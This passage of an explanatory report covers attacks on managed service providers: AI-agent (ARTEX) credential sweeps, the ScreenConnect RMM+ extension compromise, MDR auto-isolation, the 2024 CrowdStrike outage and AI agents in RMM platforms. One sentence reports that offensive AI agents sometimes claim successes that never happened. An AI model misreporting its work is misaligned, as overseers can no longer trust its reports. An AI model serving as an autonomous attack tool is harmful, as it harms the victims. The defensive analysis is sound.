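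Both accounts can be true, because an AI agent can write and run a script, and the sign-in log would look the same as if a person had done it. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that ARTEX sometimes leaves distinctive traces, so Microsoft may also have evidence that Huntress lacked. But if the agents only wrote and ran a simple script for the sweep, they saved perhaps an afternoon of a competent programmer's work.

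At a tenth of the speed, the sweep would have taken about 23 and a half hours and still ended almost a day before ConnectWise shut off access. Speed would have mattered more if ConnectWise had responded sooner. If it had cancelled the secret within an hour of the first sign-in in the main sweep, the attackers would have got through about 43% of their list, compared with only about 4% at the slower speed.

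An agent's ability to adapt would be more useful after the sign-in, because every client has different applications, users and roles. Someone or something had to choose which applications would receive the new credentials, but a script with a simple rule could have made the choices Huntress saw. Huntress described the attackers' behaviour at this stage as "fast, scripted, and notably indiscriminate". Two tenants are too few to settle the question. Microsoft saw follow-up activity in more places and may have seen more variety, but the quotations from its post do not describe any decision that required more than a script.

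The stolen credentials made the difference between failure and success, since the agents were just as fast and persistent when they failed. According to Microsoft, the group used ARTEX to guess passwords as well as to exploit application permissions. The guessing failed more than 151,000 times and never gained access, with account lockouts stopping almost 98% of the attempts. A few days later, the group used stolen credentials to get into hundreds of tenants with a small fraction of the attempts.

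Another 2026 case shows how much depended on the permissions clients had granted. Microsoft (2026) reports that a group it calls Storm-2949 broke into user accounts and then tried to add credentials to an application, as the ConnectWise attackers did. The attempt failed because the group's permissions were too weak. ConnectWise's applications already had strong permissions or could grant them to themselves.

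Attackers also used stolen credentials this way before ARTEX existed. In March 2025, Microsoft (2025) reported that Silk Typhoon, a Chinese espionage group, was using stolen keys and credentials to get into the networks of its victims' customers. Two months later, CISA warned that attackers might have obtained application secrets for Commvault's Microsoft 365 backup service, as The Hacker News reported. That case involved the same kind of product and secret, more than a year before Autumn-27 published ARTEX.

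AI probably helped Storm-0940 more with the breadth of its campaign than with the ConnectWise sweep. Microsoft says the group targeted hundreds of organisations in many industries from September onwards. Each had different systems to examine, which is tedious work that an agent can do in place of a skilled person. The FBI thinks ARTEX lets even small groups run several campaigns at once. The security company Check Point found agents running large attacks with little human input for a few hundred dollars, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026). It also found that the agents still fail and sometimes report successes that never happened. That may not matter to an attacker who can ignore most failures, and most of Storm-0940's attempts did fail.

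The automation made the activity easier to detect, a drawback for a group that wanted to spy. Microsoft found no new attack techniques in ARTEX and noted that its bursts of requests and rapid retries stand out in logs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says such tools "trade stealth for speed", though it expects future ones may be quieter. Storm-0940's conspicuous password guessing from the same address helped investigators connect the group to the ConnectWise attack.

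APT10, the group behind Cloud Hopper, used its access to providers sparingly and kept it for years. A patient attacker with ConnectWise's secret could have read a few chosen mailboxes at night, when the backup service would also be reading them. Storm-0940 instead tried more than 2,250 tenants and lost the use of the credential within two days. The secrets valid until 2028 show that it wanted to stay longer, at least in some places. The public evidence does not show why it tried so many tenants. It may have expected ConnectWise to discover the theft soon and decided to take what it could, or its operators may have given the agents a broad goal and too few limits.

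ConnectWise has not explained how the attackers stole its credentials. Agents may have found them where somebody had left them exposed, or a person may have stolen them by ordinary means and passed them to the agents. If the agents did obtain the credentials, that would have been their most important contribution, more important than the sweep that followed. Infosecurity Magazine lists ConnectWise among the organisations where the group gained privileged access, "often in less than three hours", but does not say how long it took at ConnectWise.

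Microsoft says in a summary of its research that it has seen attackers use ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets. Help Net Security reports that in one case an agent went from that search to taking data from a victim's store of passwords and keys in five minutes. If the attackers found the ConnectWise credentials through a similar search, AI would have given them access as well as speed, and Microsoft's emphasis on AI would be much easier to justify.

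## The ScreenConnect extension attacks of November 2026

On 11 November 2026, an intruder used several ScreenConnect consoles to install remote-control software on at least 288 machines in 48 organisations. ScreenConnect is a remote-access product from ConnectWise, whose application credentials attackers had stolen a month earlier. An add-on in those consoles accepted commands without using ScreenConnect's own login, so the intruder did not need a technician's password.

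### A second way into the console

Technicians use ScreenConnect to see and operate clients' computers remotely. Help Net Security's *Attackers use rogue ScreenConnect clients to spread malware* explains that the console runs on a server hosted by either ConnectWise or the provider. Technicians can also change machines without opening anyone's screen, using a feature called Run Command to send a command to a whole group at once. According to Splashtop, which sells a competing product and relays Huntress' findings, the intruder's commands ran with SYSTEM rights.

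An extension adds functions to the ScreenConnect server or connects it to another program. Third-party extensions are those that ConnectWise didn't write. A provider that lists its clients' machines in an RMM platform might use an extension to let technicians start a ScreenConnect session from that list, instead of finding the machine again in a second console.

RMM+, the extension that Huntress linked to the attack, lets other programs manage ScreenConnect sessions while nobody is working in the console. ConnectWise's *Latest Advisories* (2026) describes the extension's programming interface as "capable of executing remote commands".

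A ScreenConnect technician has an account, a role that limits what the account can do, and usually a second login factor. IT Masters Mag reports that Huntress found the RMM+ extension bypassed all three and relied on one shared access key. In versions 1.0.31 and 1.0.32, the key was blank by default, and the extension accepted a blank key. ConnectWise says providers choose a passphrase during setup to protect the interface. But if a provider had not chosen one, an outsider could pass the check without knowing any secret.

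Most of the installations Huntress examined looked legitimate. Somebody had probably added the extension for a project and left it installed. A forgotten extension causes no trouble in daily work, so a provider has little reason to notice it.

### A third of the machines in ten minutes

About a third of the 288 machines received the malware in the first ten minutes, and all of them had it within about 90 minutes. If the later infections came at an even pace, a defender who took half an hour to understand the first alert and block the commands would have saved only about half of the machines.

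The 48 organisations had an average of six affected machines each, which is few even for a small office. The intruder may have chosen only some groups of machines, and some machines may have been switched off. Huntress may not have been monitoring every computer in each organisation.

Huntress recorded a second wave on 13 November. Splashtop says it hit 205 machines in 41 organisations. Some organisations may have been in both waves, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

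These are minimum figures, because Huntress sees only its own customers. Cybernews' *IT firms and their clients hit* reports that Sophos separately found at least three ScreenConnect environments that attackers had probably hijacked.

ConnectWise counted about 400 "partner environments", the consoles of its own customers, that had at least one of five extensions from the RMM+ family installed. It stresses that having an extension does not mean that anyone broke in. Huntress' 48 organisations are places where the malware reached machines, and many of them could have shared one provider. Dividing 48 by 400 therefore doesn't give an infection rate.

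If each of the 400 consoles belonged to a provider with 36 clients, the average for the providers hit through Kaseya, they would have connected to about 14,400 organisations. The intruder might not have been able to enter them all, since some providers had presumably set a key or used a different version.

### A copy of the provider's own tool

Huntress calls the malware SCKit. It installed a second ScreenConnect program that the attackers controlled, stopped the genuine one and replaced it with the copy. The copy reused the genuine program's code libraries, so the machine still looked normal. A technician would have expected to find ScreenConnect running on a client's computer.

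The malware also added exclusions to Microsoft Defender so that the antivirus program would ignore parts of the malware. The attackers could do this because their commands ran as SYSTEM. In the Kaseya attack, the folder exclusions already existed because Kaseya had required them.

Disabling the extension stopped new commands from arriving through it but did not remove the malware. Huntress saw the infection return on some machines soon after responders reconnected them to the network. Neither Huntress nor ConnectWise has said who was behind the attacks.

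### ConnectWise's account

ConnectWise published its first advisory at 22:45 UTC on 11 November. By then it had disabled the five extensions in the consoles it could reach. Providers with their own servers had to disable the extensions themselves. On 13 November, ConnectWise said it had also disabled three other third-party extensions in its cloud and marketplace as a precaution.

The first wave came through cloud-hosted consoles, according to Huntress' *SCKit Worm Installs Rogue ScreenConnect Clients and Session Cookie Relays*. ConnectWise's hosting had not protected providers from an add-on they had installed themselves, but it let ConnectWise switch off the add-on in hundreds of consoles on the day of the attack, including those of providers whose staff had gone home. Self-hosted servers stayed exposed until somebody acted, as in the N-central attacks.

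ConnectWise said early on 12 November that it had found no evidence of a break-in to its own infrastructure "or a vulnerability in ScreenConnect itself". Huntress warned that the newest versions of ScreenConnect were affected, according to Cybernews. Both statements can be true because the faulty check was in the extension, which meant a provider could install every ScreenConnect update and still be exposed.

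Later that day, ConnectWise revised its statement to say only that it had no evidence that the attackers had gained initial access through a ScreenConnect vulnerability. The new wording was more accurate, because SCKit also tried to spread through an older flaw in ScreenConnect.

ConnectWise still bears some responsibility because its platform allowed an extension to run commands as SYSTEM without checking who had sent them. A year earlier, ConnectWise's *ScreenConnect 25.8 Security Patch* (2025) had introduced integrity checks on new extensions. Such checks can help keep out a tampered extension, but a genuine copy of RMM+ with a blank key is just as dangerous. In the same month as the patch, ConnectWise advised providers to install only the extensions they needed and to avoid long-lived credentials. A provider that followed this advice would have removed a leftover copy of RMM+. On the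 day of the attack, ConnectWise found out which hosted consoles had the extensions. It could evidently have done so earlier, but it may have had no reason to look.

On 16 November, ConnectWise announced that its investigation was complete, although researchers were still reporting attacks on self-hosted servers. The announcement did not name a cause, and ConnectWise had earlier said only that attackers "may" have abused the extensions. Huntress has stronger evidence. It saw commands reach machines with no matching login and found logs that linked the commands to RMM+. By 1 December, ConnectWise had published no further update. It cannot see inside its customers' environments, so it does not know how many machines still have the malware.

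### Why an integration can have more power than a technician

An integration, meaning any connection that lets one program act in another, often serves every technician at a provider, so it needs access to all the clients they look after. In the earlier example, a provider has 1,000 machines and one technician's account covers 200 of them. An intruder who steals that technician's password must still get past the second login factor, and then reaches only those 200. An intruder who can use an integration like RMM+, which the provider may have added only for convenience, could reach all 1,000 without a second factor.

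Technicians also give a provider chances to notice misuse. A technician may question a midnight request to approve a login, and the provider closes technicians' accounts when they leave. A shared key has no owner, so it can still work after everyone who knew its purpose has left. Investigators may find nothing in the login records, because nobody logged in. Even the spies in Operation Cloud Hopper had to use real technicians' accounts, which left sign-ins that someone could question.

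Some of this is hard to avoid. For example, backup services, ticketing systems, billing tools and, more recently, connectors for AI models need some form of access without a person present.

But such access can be limited. A tool that only opens support sessions doesn't need to run commands on whole groups of machines, and a key can be valid for only one client or for 30 days. Narrow keys take more work, though, and one that expires can break the integration when technicians need it, so a busy provider may prefer a key that covers everything and never expires.

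### When a client's machine attacks the technician

A remote session lets files travel in both directions between two computers. Normally the technician has to confirm before a file from the other side runs. ConnectWise's *ScreenConnect™ 26.6.5 Security Patch* (2026) describes a flaw that could let files transfer and run without this confirmation. An infected computer at a dental practice could then take over the computer of the technician who connects to repair it.

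The technician's computer is a more valuable target. Its browser may hold a session cookie, a small piece of data the ScreenConnect server uses to recognize a technician who has already logged in. An attacker who copies the cookie may be able to use the console without a password or second factor and reach other clients through it.

ConnectWise warned of the flaw on 3 September and released the fix on 8 September. The flaw has a severity score of 9.9 out of 10. CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws on 11 September, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *ConnectWise security advisory (AV26-903)* (2026).

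The flaw was in the program on technicians' computers, so updating the server did not fix it. ConnectWise said in September that it had updated cloud deployments automatically, and a provider could easily have concluded that no further action was needed. In November, ConnectWise told all providers to check the version on every technician's computer. ThreatRoundup's *688,000 Requests and a 9-Second Takeover* (2026) reports that Huntress had found technicians using much older versions weeks after the fix.

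Huntress has reported three campaigns in which machines at the far end of a session attacked whoever connected to them, with different results:

| Campaign in 2026 | What the attackers tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Modified ScreenConnect programs, reported by early September | Pass malware to machines that connected | Worm-like spread |
| False guests in support sessions, 20 October to 16 November | Make technicians' computers run a file | At least one takeover |
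| SCKit, November | Infect a technician, then use the stolen login to reach other clients | No success seen |

Huntress' *Rogue ScreenConnect Installations Across Unrelated Hosts Suggest Worm-Like Activity* describes the first campaign, in which attackers tricked people into installing attacker-controlled ScreenConnect programs. ConnectWise has not confirmed that this campaign used the flaw it fixed in September.

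Huntress' *CVE-2026-84869 in ScreenConnect Exploited to Run Malicious Files on MSP Technician Accounts* attributes the second campaign to the September flaw. The attackers joined sessions on 42 providers' servers as guests, the role normally held by the person receiving help. They made at least 688,000 requests to run a file, according to Network Security Magazine's *Hackers Exploit Critical ScreenConnect Flaw to Hijack MSP Technician PCs Without Warning*. Over four weeks, that averages one request per server about every two and a half minutes. The attackers probably repeated the requests because the attack works only when a technician with an outdated program is in the session.

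One such technician joined on 12 November. About nine seconds after the file arrived, a ScreenConnect program on the technician's computer was in contact with the attackers, and no prompt had appeared on the screen. One known takeover from 688,000 requests is a tiny success rate, but sending them took the attackers almost no resources, and a single technician may have access to dozens of clients.

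SCKit was designed to act even faster, sending a file to the technician about two and a half seconds after a session began and then using the stolen cookie to enter other clients' machines. Huntress did not see it successfully spread to technicians, and every attempt to reuse cookies had failed in the records it had examined. ConnectWise confirmed that the September fix blocks the first step. Some attempts may therefore have failed because technicians had the fix, but the malware may also have been faulty.

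When a client reports a strange problem, a technician will usually connect to the machine to look at it, and these attackers were waiting for that connection. ConnectWise told providers to examine suspect machines with separate security software, not through ScreenConnect. A provider without such software would have to send someone to the client's office or talk an employee through unplugging the computer. Changing the technician's password isn't enough, because a stolen cookie can keep working until the provider ends all open sessions.

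Help Net Security reports that on 1 December Huntress released a product that lets organisations approve some remote-access tools and block the rest. Huntress says the product also blocks attackers' own copies of legitimate tools, which would include the ScreenConnect programs that SCKit installed. The product would be less useful against the first step of the November attack, because those commands came through a console that the provider had approved.

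## Managed detection providers and the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024

The security companies that investigated the N-central and ScreenConnect attacks also have extensive control over clients' machines. A managed detection and response (MDR) provider such as Huntress or Sophos may disconnect a computer from the network at night without asking the client. Clients agree to this because an attacker can encrypt a network before the staff arrive for work. But the provider can also disconnect a healthy machine by mistake, and a mistake in an automatic rule can affect many clients at once. Security software can also stop a machine without a false alarm. In July 2024 a faulty file from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, with no attacker involved.

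### What clients authorise in advance

Sophos' service terms of 9 October 2026, *Managed Detection and Response and Managed Detection and Response Plus*, let a client choose how much Sophos may do on its own. In "Authorize" mode, Sophos acts first and informs the client afterwards. In "Collaborate" mode, Sophos needs the client's written consent, except for steps such as collecting evidence. In this mode, the client can also allow Sophos to act without consent if none of the client's contacts answers. In "Notify Only" mode, Sophos gives advice and leaves the client to act on it.

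The possible actions go well beyond isolating a computer (blocking its network connections). Sophos lists ending programs, deleting files, disabling accounts, blocking internet addresses, resetting passwords and second login factors, and pulling back delivered emails. On machines that run Sophos' own software, its analysts can also open a remote command line. This access is open-ended, much like a technician's ability to run scripts through an RMM platform. A client in Authorize mode has therefore given a second company something close to administrator access.

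Sophos warns in its terms that the changes it makes could interrupt or degrade the client's systems, and that Notify Only can delay containment. It accepts no liability for a new or worsening attack if the client refused a request to make changes. By restricting Sophos's changes, a client therefore reduces the risk of a mistake but takes on more of the risk of an attack.

Many small clients get the service through an MSP, which selects the mode and answers Sophos' calls. The MSP must also explain the risks and obtain the client's consent. If it does this in a paragraph of a long contract, the owner of a dental practice may not know that Sophos can isolate the reception computer.

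Other companies have different defaults. Trend Micro needs approval to isolate a machine, sign a user out or run a script, unless the client has switched on automatic approval. Secureworks also asks first, but a client can authorise some actions in advance by writing playbooks, which are prepared sets of steps. Guardz analysts may sign a user out of all sessions unless the client changes the setting. This is a mild measure, since the user can log straight back in.

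### Lifting an isolation and exempting machines

Rapid7 (2023) told clients of its MDR service that they could always lift an isolation themselves from its console. Clients of Arctic Wolf, another MDR provider, have less control. According to Arctic Wolf's *Lift host containment*, the company manages isolation on Windows machines that use its own software and containment driver. The instructions explain how a client can check that Arctic Wolf has lifted the isolation, but not how to lift it.

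A shop with a wrongly isolated till would prefer Rapid7's arrangement. But if the client can release a machine, an attacker with the client's password may be able to release it too, which is a security argument for keeping the control with the provider.

Some actions cannot easily be undone. Sophos's list of actions pairs isolating a machine with reconnecting it, and disabling an account with enabling it, but has no counterpart to deleting a file. If an analyst deletes a file that the accounting software needs, somebody has to reinstall the software or restore a backup.

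Clients can also exempt machines in advance. Clients setting up Rapid7's Active Response, an optional extra, list the servers, users and devices that analysts must not isolate or disable. Rapid7 caps the list at 1,000 machines and 1,000 users, according to its *Eligibility Requirements*, far more than a small business would need. Microsoft lets administrators exempt groups of devices and individual network addresses from its automatic responses.

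Exemptions protect the machines whose loss would do the most harm, but attackers target the same machines. In the N-central attacks, the intruders usually looked first for domain controllers, which Rapid7 uses as its example of a machine that needs different treatment. If a client exempts its domain controller, the provider can't isolate that machine by mistake, but the provider also has to reach someone at the client when an attack is real.

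An MSP may have to make such choices for dozens of clients. Huntress' *Isolated Host Exclusion* explains that MSPs can exempt single machines or whole organisations from isolation. In *Huntress Managed Response settings at organizational level*, Swift (April 2024) asked Huntress to let MSPs set isolation and automatic repairs separately for each client. Another user agreed, because his clients had "different tolerances" for both. A factory that runs overnight has good reason to want different rules from an office that closes at five, so a single setting for all clients will suit one of them badly.

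### From an alert to an isolated machine

Huntress' *Explaining an Incident* follows one alert through the company's operations centre. The alert was an unusual type, so the analysts first looked up the rule that triggered it. They found that a command on the machine had contacted a website on a public list of trusted sites that attackers often use for phishing, or tricking people into giving up passwords or running malicious files. The analysts concluded that the user had probably been phished, and isolated the machine.

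They judged an attack probable and acted before they were certain. The connection alone would have been weak evidence, because ordinary programs also contact trusted websites, but waiting could have given an attacker time to move to other machines.

Isolation usually leaves a connection open for the security company. Microsoft blocks a device's external connections except those to required security services, and a machine that Huntress isolates still sends data to Huntress. Analysts can therefore keep investigating while the computer appears offline to its user.

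Sophos aims to open a case within two minutes of receiving a detection and to take a first step, which may be only a phone call or the collection of evidence, within another 30 minutes. In the ScreenConnect extension attacks, a third of the affected machines had the malware within ten minutes, so even a provider that met both targets would have been late for many of them. Sophos makes a firmer promise to buyers of its more expensive tier, a response within 60 minutes in 90% of serious cases. The 60 minutes start only when Sophos' staff classify the case as serious.

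An analyst who reviews alerts can still make mistakes. At-Bay, an insurer that also sells MDR, describes an alert about a public server at an educational non-profit with 20 to 100 employees. At-Bay's analyst thought someone was stealing administrators' credentials and isolated the server, but the alert was false. At-Bay cites the case to show how quickly it resolved the problem, and that speed is a fair defence of acting early when only one server is affected.

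### One mistake across many clients

An automatic rule that wrongly flags a common file can cut off every machine that has the file, whereas an analyst who misjudges one alert usually cuts off one machine. Huntress claims to protect 6 million endpoints, so a rule that wrongly cut off one in a thousand of them would affect 6,000 machines.

DTC, an American MSP with nearly 500 clients, says this happened to it twice on a smaller scale. According to Blackpoint Cyber, DTC's previous MDR product isolated 350 machines at several clients at once. Both incidents were false alarms, and they affected more than 25 locations and caused up to a full day of downtime. Nate Smith, DTC's chief technology officer, found that nobody had checked the alerts before the product acted. Blackpoint later won DTC's business and published the story as advertising, without a reply from the earlier provider, so the figures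 should be treated with caution.

Better-documented cases involve the tools that MSPs use. On one New Year's Day, a Microsoft Defender update wrongly flagged a file belonging to N-able, which makes N-central. Mechdyne, which manages computers for other companies, reports that SentinelOne, a different security product, reacted to the update by blocking the file and isolating the machines that had it. The computers looked offline and unusable to their users, but Mechdyne could still reach them through one port that stayed open for remote management.

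Mechdyne left the machines isolated until N-able confirmed that the file was genuine, because it could not rule out that attackers had tampered with N-able's software, as intruders had done at SolarWinds in 2020. This was sensible, but the length of the outage then depended on how quickly N-able could respond on a public holiday.

In May 2026 Defender made a similar mistake about Datto RMM and quarantined the main program of its management agent, so the affected machines lost contact with the provider's console. Kaseya's *Datto RMM* (2026) shows that Microsoft had corrected its detection rules about six and a half hours after Kaseya's first notice. The correction prevented new cases but did not restore the program on machines where Defender had already removed it. Microsoft had no automatic way to restore it, and providers could not send out the repair through the management agent as they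 normally would, so somebody had to repair those machines by hand.

The mistake happened again with the next version. Kaseya's *Datto RMM* (2026), a postmortem of an incident on 29 June, again attributes the problem to an update to a third party's detection rules. Providers could have avoided both incidents by exempting the management agent's folders from scanning, but the attackers who exploited Kaseya's software in 2021 had hidden their ransomware in exempted folders. For the May incident, Kaseya suggested permitting only one exact file, which Defender would recognise by its digital fingerprint. This leaves attackers much less room to hide malware, although each new version of the agent needs a new permission.

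Automatic account lockouts can spread just as widely. Unlike someone whose laptop has been isolated, a locked-out user can't get back into the account by borrowing a colleague's machine. In April 2025, Microsoft Entra ID, which manages user accounts for Microsoft 365, locked out users at many organisations. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* explains that a new Microsoft tool for finding leaked passwords wrongly marked legitimate users as high-risk. Some of the accounts had passwords that weren't used anywhere else, according to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*. Microsoft blamed errors in its internal logging.

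### How far software decides alone

Microsoft already lets software isolate machines without an analyst. Its attack disruption feature connects signals from different systems, using what the company calls AI-driven correlation, and isolates a device only when confidence is high enough. Microsoft says it keeps this threshold at 99% precision, so about one isolation in a hundred would be a mistake.

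That 99% precision figure is Microsoft's own, and it would be the same whether the mistakes were spread out or happened together. In 10,000 isolations, about 100 would be wrong. Few people would notice if those were spread across 100 organisations over a year, but one bad rule could cause them all in an hour, and they could all fall on the clients of one small MSP.

Other providers let the client set limits on how they respond to threats. In an example policy from Deepwatch, an analyst has to approve the isolation of an employee's workstation during business hours, but at night and on weekends the system acts alone. Servers are set to observation only at all times. This makes sense for workstations because a mistaken isolation at midnight disrupts little work, and an attacker at that hour has more time before anyone notices. The schedule works less well for a business that is open on Saturdays.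 Field Effect's *Active Response* offers settings from "Off" to "Aggressive" and recommends starting with the default, "Balanced".

Sophos's terms define a response action as one the company takes "manually or through Sophos's automated systems". The modes determine whether Sophos must ask the client, but they don't cover whether a person at Sophos has looked at the case. A client in Authorize mode may therefore have approved automatic isolation as well as analysts' decisions, and may want to ask how often a person is involved.

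The software in these examples chooses from a short list of actions. If it isolates a machine by mistake, that is usually easy to undo once somebody notices, because the machine still runs and the security company can still reach it. The machines that crashed on 19 July 2024 were much harder to repair.

### Why CrowdStrike's checks accepted the file

CrowdStrike sells a managed detection and response (MDR) service, but the faulty file also went to customers who bought only its security software, Falcon. Falcon puts a program called a sensor on each computer. CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor from time to time, and between versions it sends out small content files with new patterns of suspicious behaviour to look for.

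CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a counting error. In February 2024 the company added a new type of pattern to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange messages. The written definition required each pattern to compare 21 pieces of information, but the sensor supplied only 20.

This had no effect for almost five months because every earlier pattern of this type had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the 21st position, so the sensor never checked the missing entry. On 19 July, one of two new patterns required a specific value there. The sensor looked for a 21st entry in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

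| Date in 2024 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | CrowdStrike releases sensor version 7.11 with the counting error |
| 5 March | The new type passes a stress test, and its first pattern goes out |
| 8–24 April | Three more patterns go out and work normally |
| 19 July, 04:09 | The faulty file goes out |
| 19 July, 05:27 | CrowdStrike withdraws it |
| 30 July, 00:00 | About 99% of Windows sensors are online, compared with before the update |

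Before release, an automatic checker compared the file's new patterns with the written definition, but not with the sensor that would have to read them. The file matched the definition, which wrongly allowed 21 inputs.

The tests had missed the error because none of them required the sensor to read the 21st value, which it lacked. During development, CrowdStrike had run a fixed set of 12 automated test cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st position. The stress test in March also used a pattern that matched any value. These tests did confirm that the new type could detect attacks.

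CrowdStrike then released the July patterns without trying them on a running sensor. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company did so because the test in March had gone well, earlier patterns had worked, and it trusted its checker. The Stack criticised CrowdStrike for relying on a checker instead of real tests. A trial on a single Windows computer would very probably have caught the problem, because the crash came the next time Windows reported a message of the relevant kind.

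The review also describes the part of the sensor that reads these files as "designed to gracefully handle exceptions from potentially problematic content". Two weeks later, the root cause analysis found that this part did not check whether an entry existed before reading it. CrowdStrike had added the check on 25 July.

### Why it went to everyone at once

CrowdStrike already released new sensor versions in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not stage content files or let customers delay them. The company regarded these files as configuration data rather than program code, and it wanted to send them out quickly to keep up with attackers' changing methods.

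A careful customer could therefore stay two versions behind to avoid faulty software and still receive the file, if its version was 7.11 or later. Faulty data can crash a program just as badly as faulty code, though the distinction between the two made sense to CrowdStrike's engineers. This program ran in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a crash stops the whole computer rather than only the program that failed.

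The faulty file was available for 78 minutes. According to GeekWire, Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, or about 109,000 for each minute it was available. Computers that were off the whole time were unaffected. The file went out just after midnight in New York and in the early afternoon in Sydney, so an American office worker's laptop was more likely to avoid it than an Australian one or a server that ran day and night.

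The 8.5 million affected devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft attributed the wide disruption to CrowdStrike's use by large organisations that run many critical services. United Airlines was still warning of delays the next day. The number of crashed machines is therefore a poor measure of the harm, since one crashed computer at an airport gate can delay more people than a hundred crashed laptops.

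### Repairing the machines by hand

CrowdStrike withdrew the file, which protected machines that had not yet received it but did little for those that had crashed. The sensor stores content files on the disk, and its driver loads early in Windows startup. When a crashed machine restarted, it was likely to read the same file and crash again before it could fetch the correction.

The remedy was to start Windows in safe mode, which loads only essential components, and delete the file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* says that someone had to do this on each computer unless administrators could automate it. An RMM platform couldn't help with a machine in this state, because its management agent also needs a working Windows. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) stresses that this "was not a Microsoft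 incident", but the company still assigned hundreds of engineers to the recovery.

For an MSP the arithmetic is unpleasant. Take the earlier example of a provider with 50 clients and 20 machines at each, and suppose that all 1,000 machines crashed and each needed 15 minutes of work:

- 1,000 machines × 15 minutes = 250 hours
- 250 hours ÷ 5 technicians = 50 hours each

Five technicians would need more than a working week, not counting travel between 50 offices. They would also have to decide which clients to help first.

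The same method gives a rough estimate of the worldwide repair cost. If each of the 8.5 million machines took 15 minutes to repair at $50 an hour, both invented figures, the work would have taken about 2.1 million hours and cost about $106 million. Automation would have reduced that total, while machines that were hard to reach would have added to it. The estimate leaves out cancelled flights, lost sales and idle staff, which probably cost far more than the technicians' time.

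Many systems were working again within hours. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), the number of Windows sensors online was back to about 99% of its level before the update by the evening of 29 July, US time. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so CrowdStrike could reasonably treat this as a return to normal. But the figure includes sensors that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines that were working again may have been somewhat lower.

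### An outage that nobody was steering

The Kaseya attackers reached about 1,500 businesses by bypassing the login on each provider's server. CrowdStrike's own staff crashed 8.5 million machines by sending out a faulty file through the normal update channel after it had passed the company's checks. A second login factor or a restricted console would not have prevented the crashes, because those controls block unauthorised users and everyone involved was authorised.

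The accident was also limited in that the faulty file could crash a computer but did not copy data or create accounts. No attacker was choosing targets, and none adapted when CrowdStrike withdrew the file. Deleting it made a computer work again, whereas technicians cleaning up after the N-central attackers had to find every way back in that the attackers had left.

CrowdStrike says the flaw let the sensor read the wrong memory but not write to memory at will, and that independent reviewers had examined this. Crashing a computer through a data file is also much easier than controlling it through one, so the outage does not show that an intruder at CrowdStrike could have taken over the affected machines with a content file. An intruder who could change the sensor program itself would be far more dangerous, but the events of July 2024 did not test the protections around that program.

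### Staged release

After the outage, CrowdStrike extended staged release to content files. Each new pattern first goes to a small test group, called a canary deployment, and then to successively larger groups, called rings, if it causes no trouble. The company waits after each step to collect data, and can reverse the update if machines crash or false alarms increase. It also began testing every new pattern before release, and it corrected the counting error in the sensor.

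If the first group to receive the update had contained 1% of the machines that crashed, and CrowdStrike had noticed the crashes before sending the update to the next group, 85,000 machines would have needed repair instead of 8.5 million. Releasing an update in stages limits the damage this way only if the wait between groups is longer than the time CrowdStrike needs to notice a problem. In July 2024 it took 78 minutes to withdraw the file with millions of machines down, and a fault in a much smaller group could take longer to notice. Crashed machines send no reports, so CrowdStrike has to watch for sensors that stop reporting.

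Customers can now also choose where and when they receive content updates. A hospital might update office laptops at once but wait a few hours to update the servers that store patient records, leaving those servers without the newest detections in the meantime. The delay is probably worth it for an ordinary new detection pattern, but may not be for one aimed at an attack already under way. If every customer with important systems chose to wait, the early groups would consist mostly of simple office machines, and a fault that affects only complicated servers could pass through them unnoticed.

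## AI agents inside remote-management platforms

Attackers used Kaseya's VSA platform to spread ransomware in 2021. Kaseya and its competitors N-able and ConnectWise now sell AI that can act through their products. An AI agent uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through software tools. At an MSP, an agent might read a support ticket, look up the affected computer, and run a script on it. The products differ in what the AI may change, whether a technician must approve first, and how many clients it can reach.

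### What Kaseya has released

In 2025 Kaseya promised a "Digital Workforce" of AI specialists that would "think, assess and act" like a top technician. On 28 April 2026 it launched what it called the first agentic IT management platform. Kaseya (2026) claimed that the platform sorts tickets, contains threats, verifies backups and improves workflows "without manual intervention".

The first specialist on general sale, Ticket Triage, did much less. It sorts new support requests by type and urgency and assigns each one to a suitable technician. A mistake may delay a repair or put the wrong amount on a bill, but it doesn't change anything on a client's computer. Kaseya had tried the tool on over 4,000 tickets in a test environment, with more than 25 providers and its own help desk. That is roughly 150 tickets per participant, too few to reveal many rare mistakes.

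In April, Kaseya also released a security product that collects records from more than 60 kinds of source and can contain threats automatically. Like an MDR provider's automatic isolation, it risks cutting off healthy machines.

By June, Kaseya was describing a more cautious plan, in which its AI agents would find problems, suggest remedies and act "with technician approval" (Salivio, 2026, *Kaseya opens Intelligence platform to Claude, Copilot*). It expected early access later that year and general availability in 2027. Jason Fry, who runs the MSP Global Four, told ITPro that Kaseya would need "another year or so" to get everything in place.

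Fairfield (2026) reports in *Kaseya Expands Agentic IT Platform With MCP Servers, AI Skills* that on 17 November Kaseya released Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers for Datto RMM, the ticketing system Autotask, and IT Glue, where providers keep notes on clients' systems. An MCP server lets an AI model read data from another program and call its functions. The servers are in early access and come with 17 ready-made workflows, which Kaseya calls skills. A technician can ask a model such as Anthropic's Claude why a client's laptop keeps failing, and the model can fetch the ticket history, device data and notes itself.

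Connecting an AI model to a remote-management platform adds the AI company as a fourth party, alongside the software maker, the provider and the client. If the model runs on the AI company's servers, the client's data passes through that company too. According to ITWeb, Kaseya plans to offer AI agents in 2027 through a product called Agent Center, and it will build and test those agents itself.

### Which functions change a client's machines

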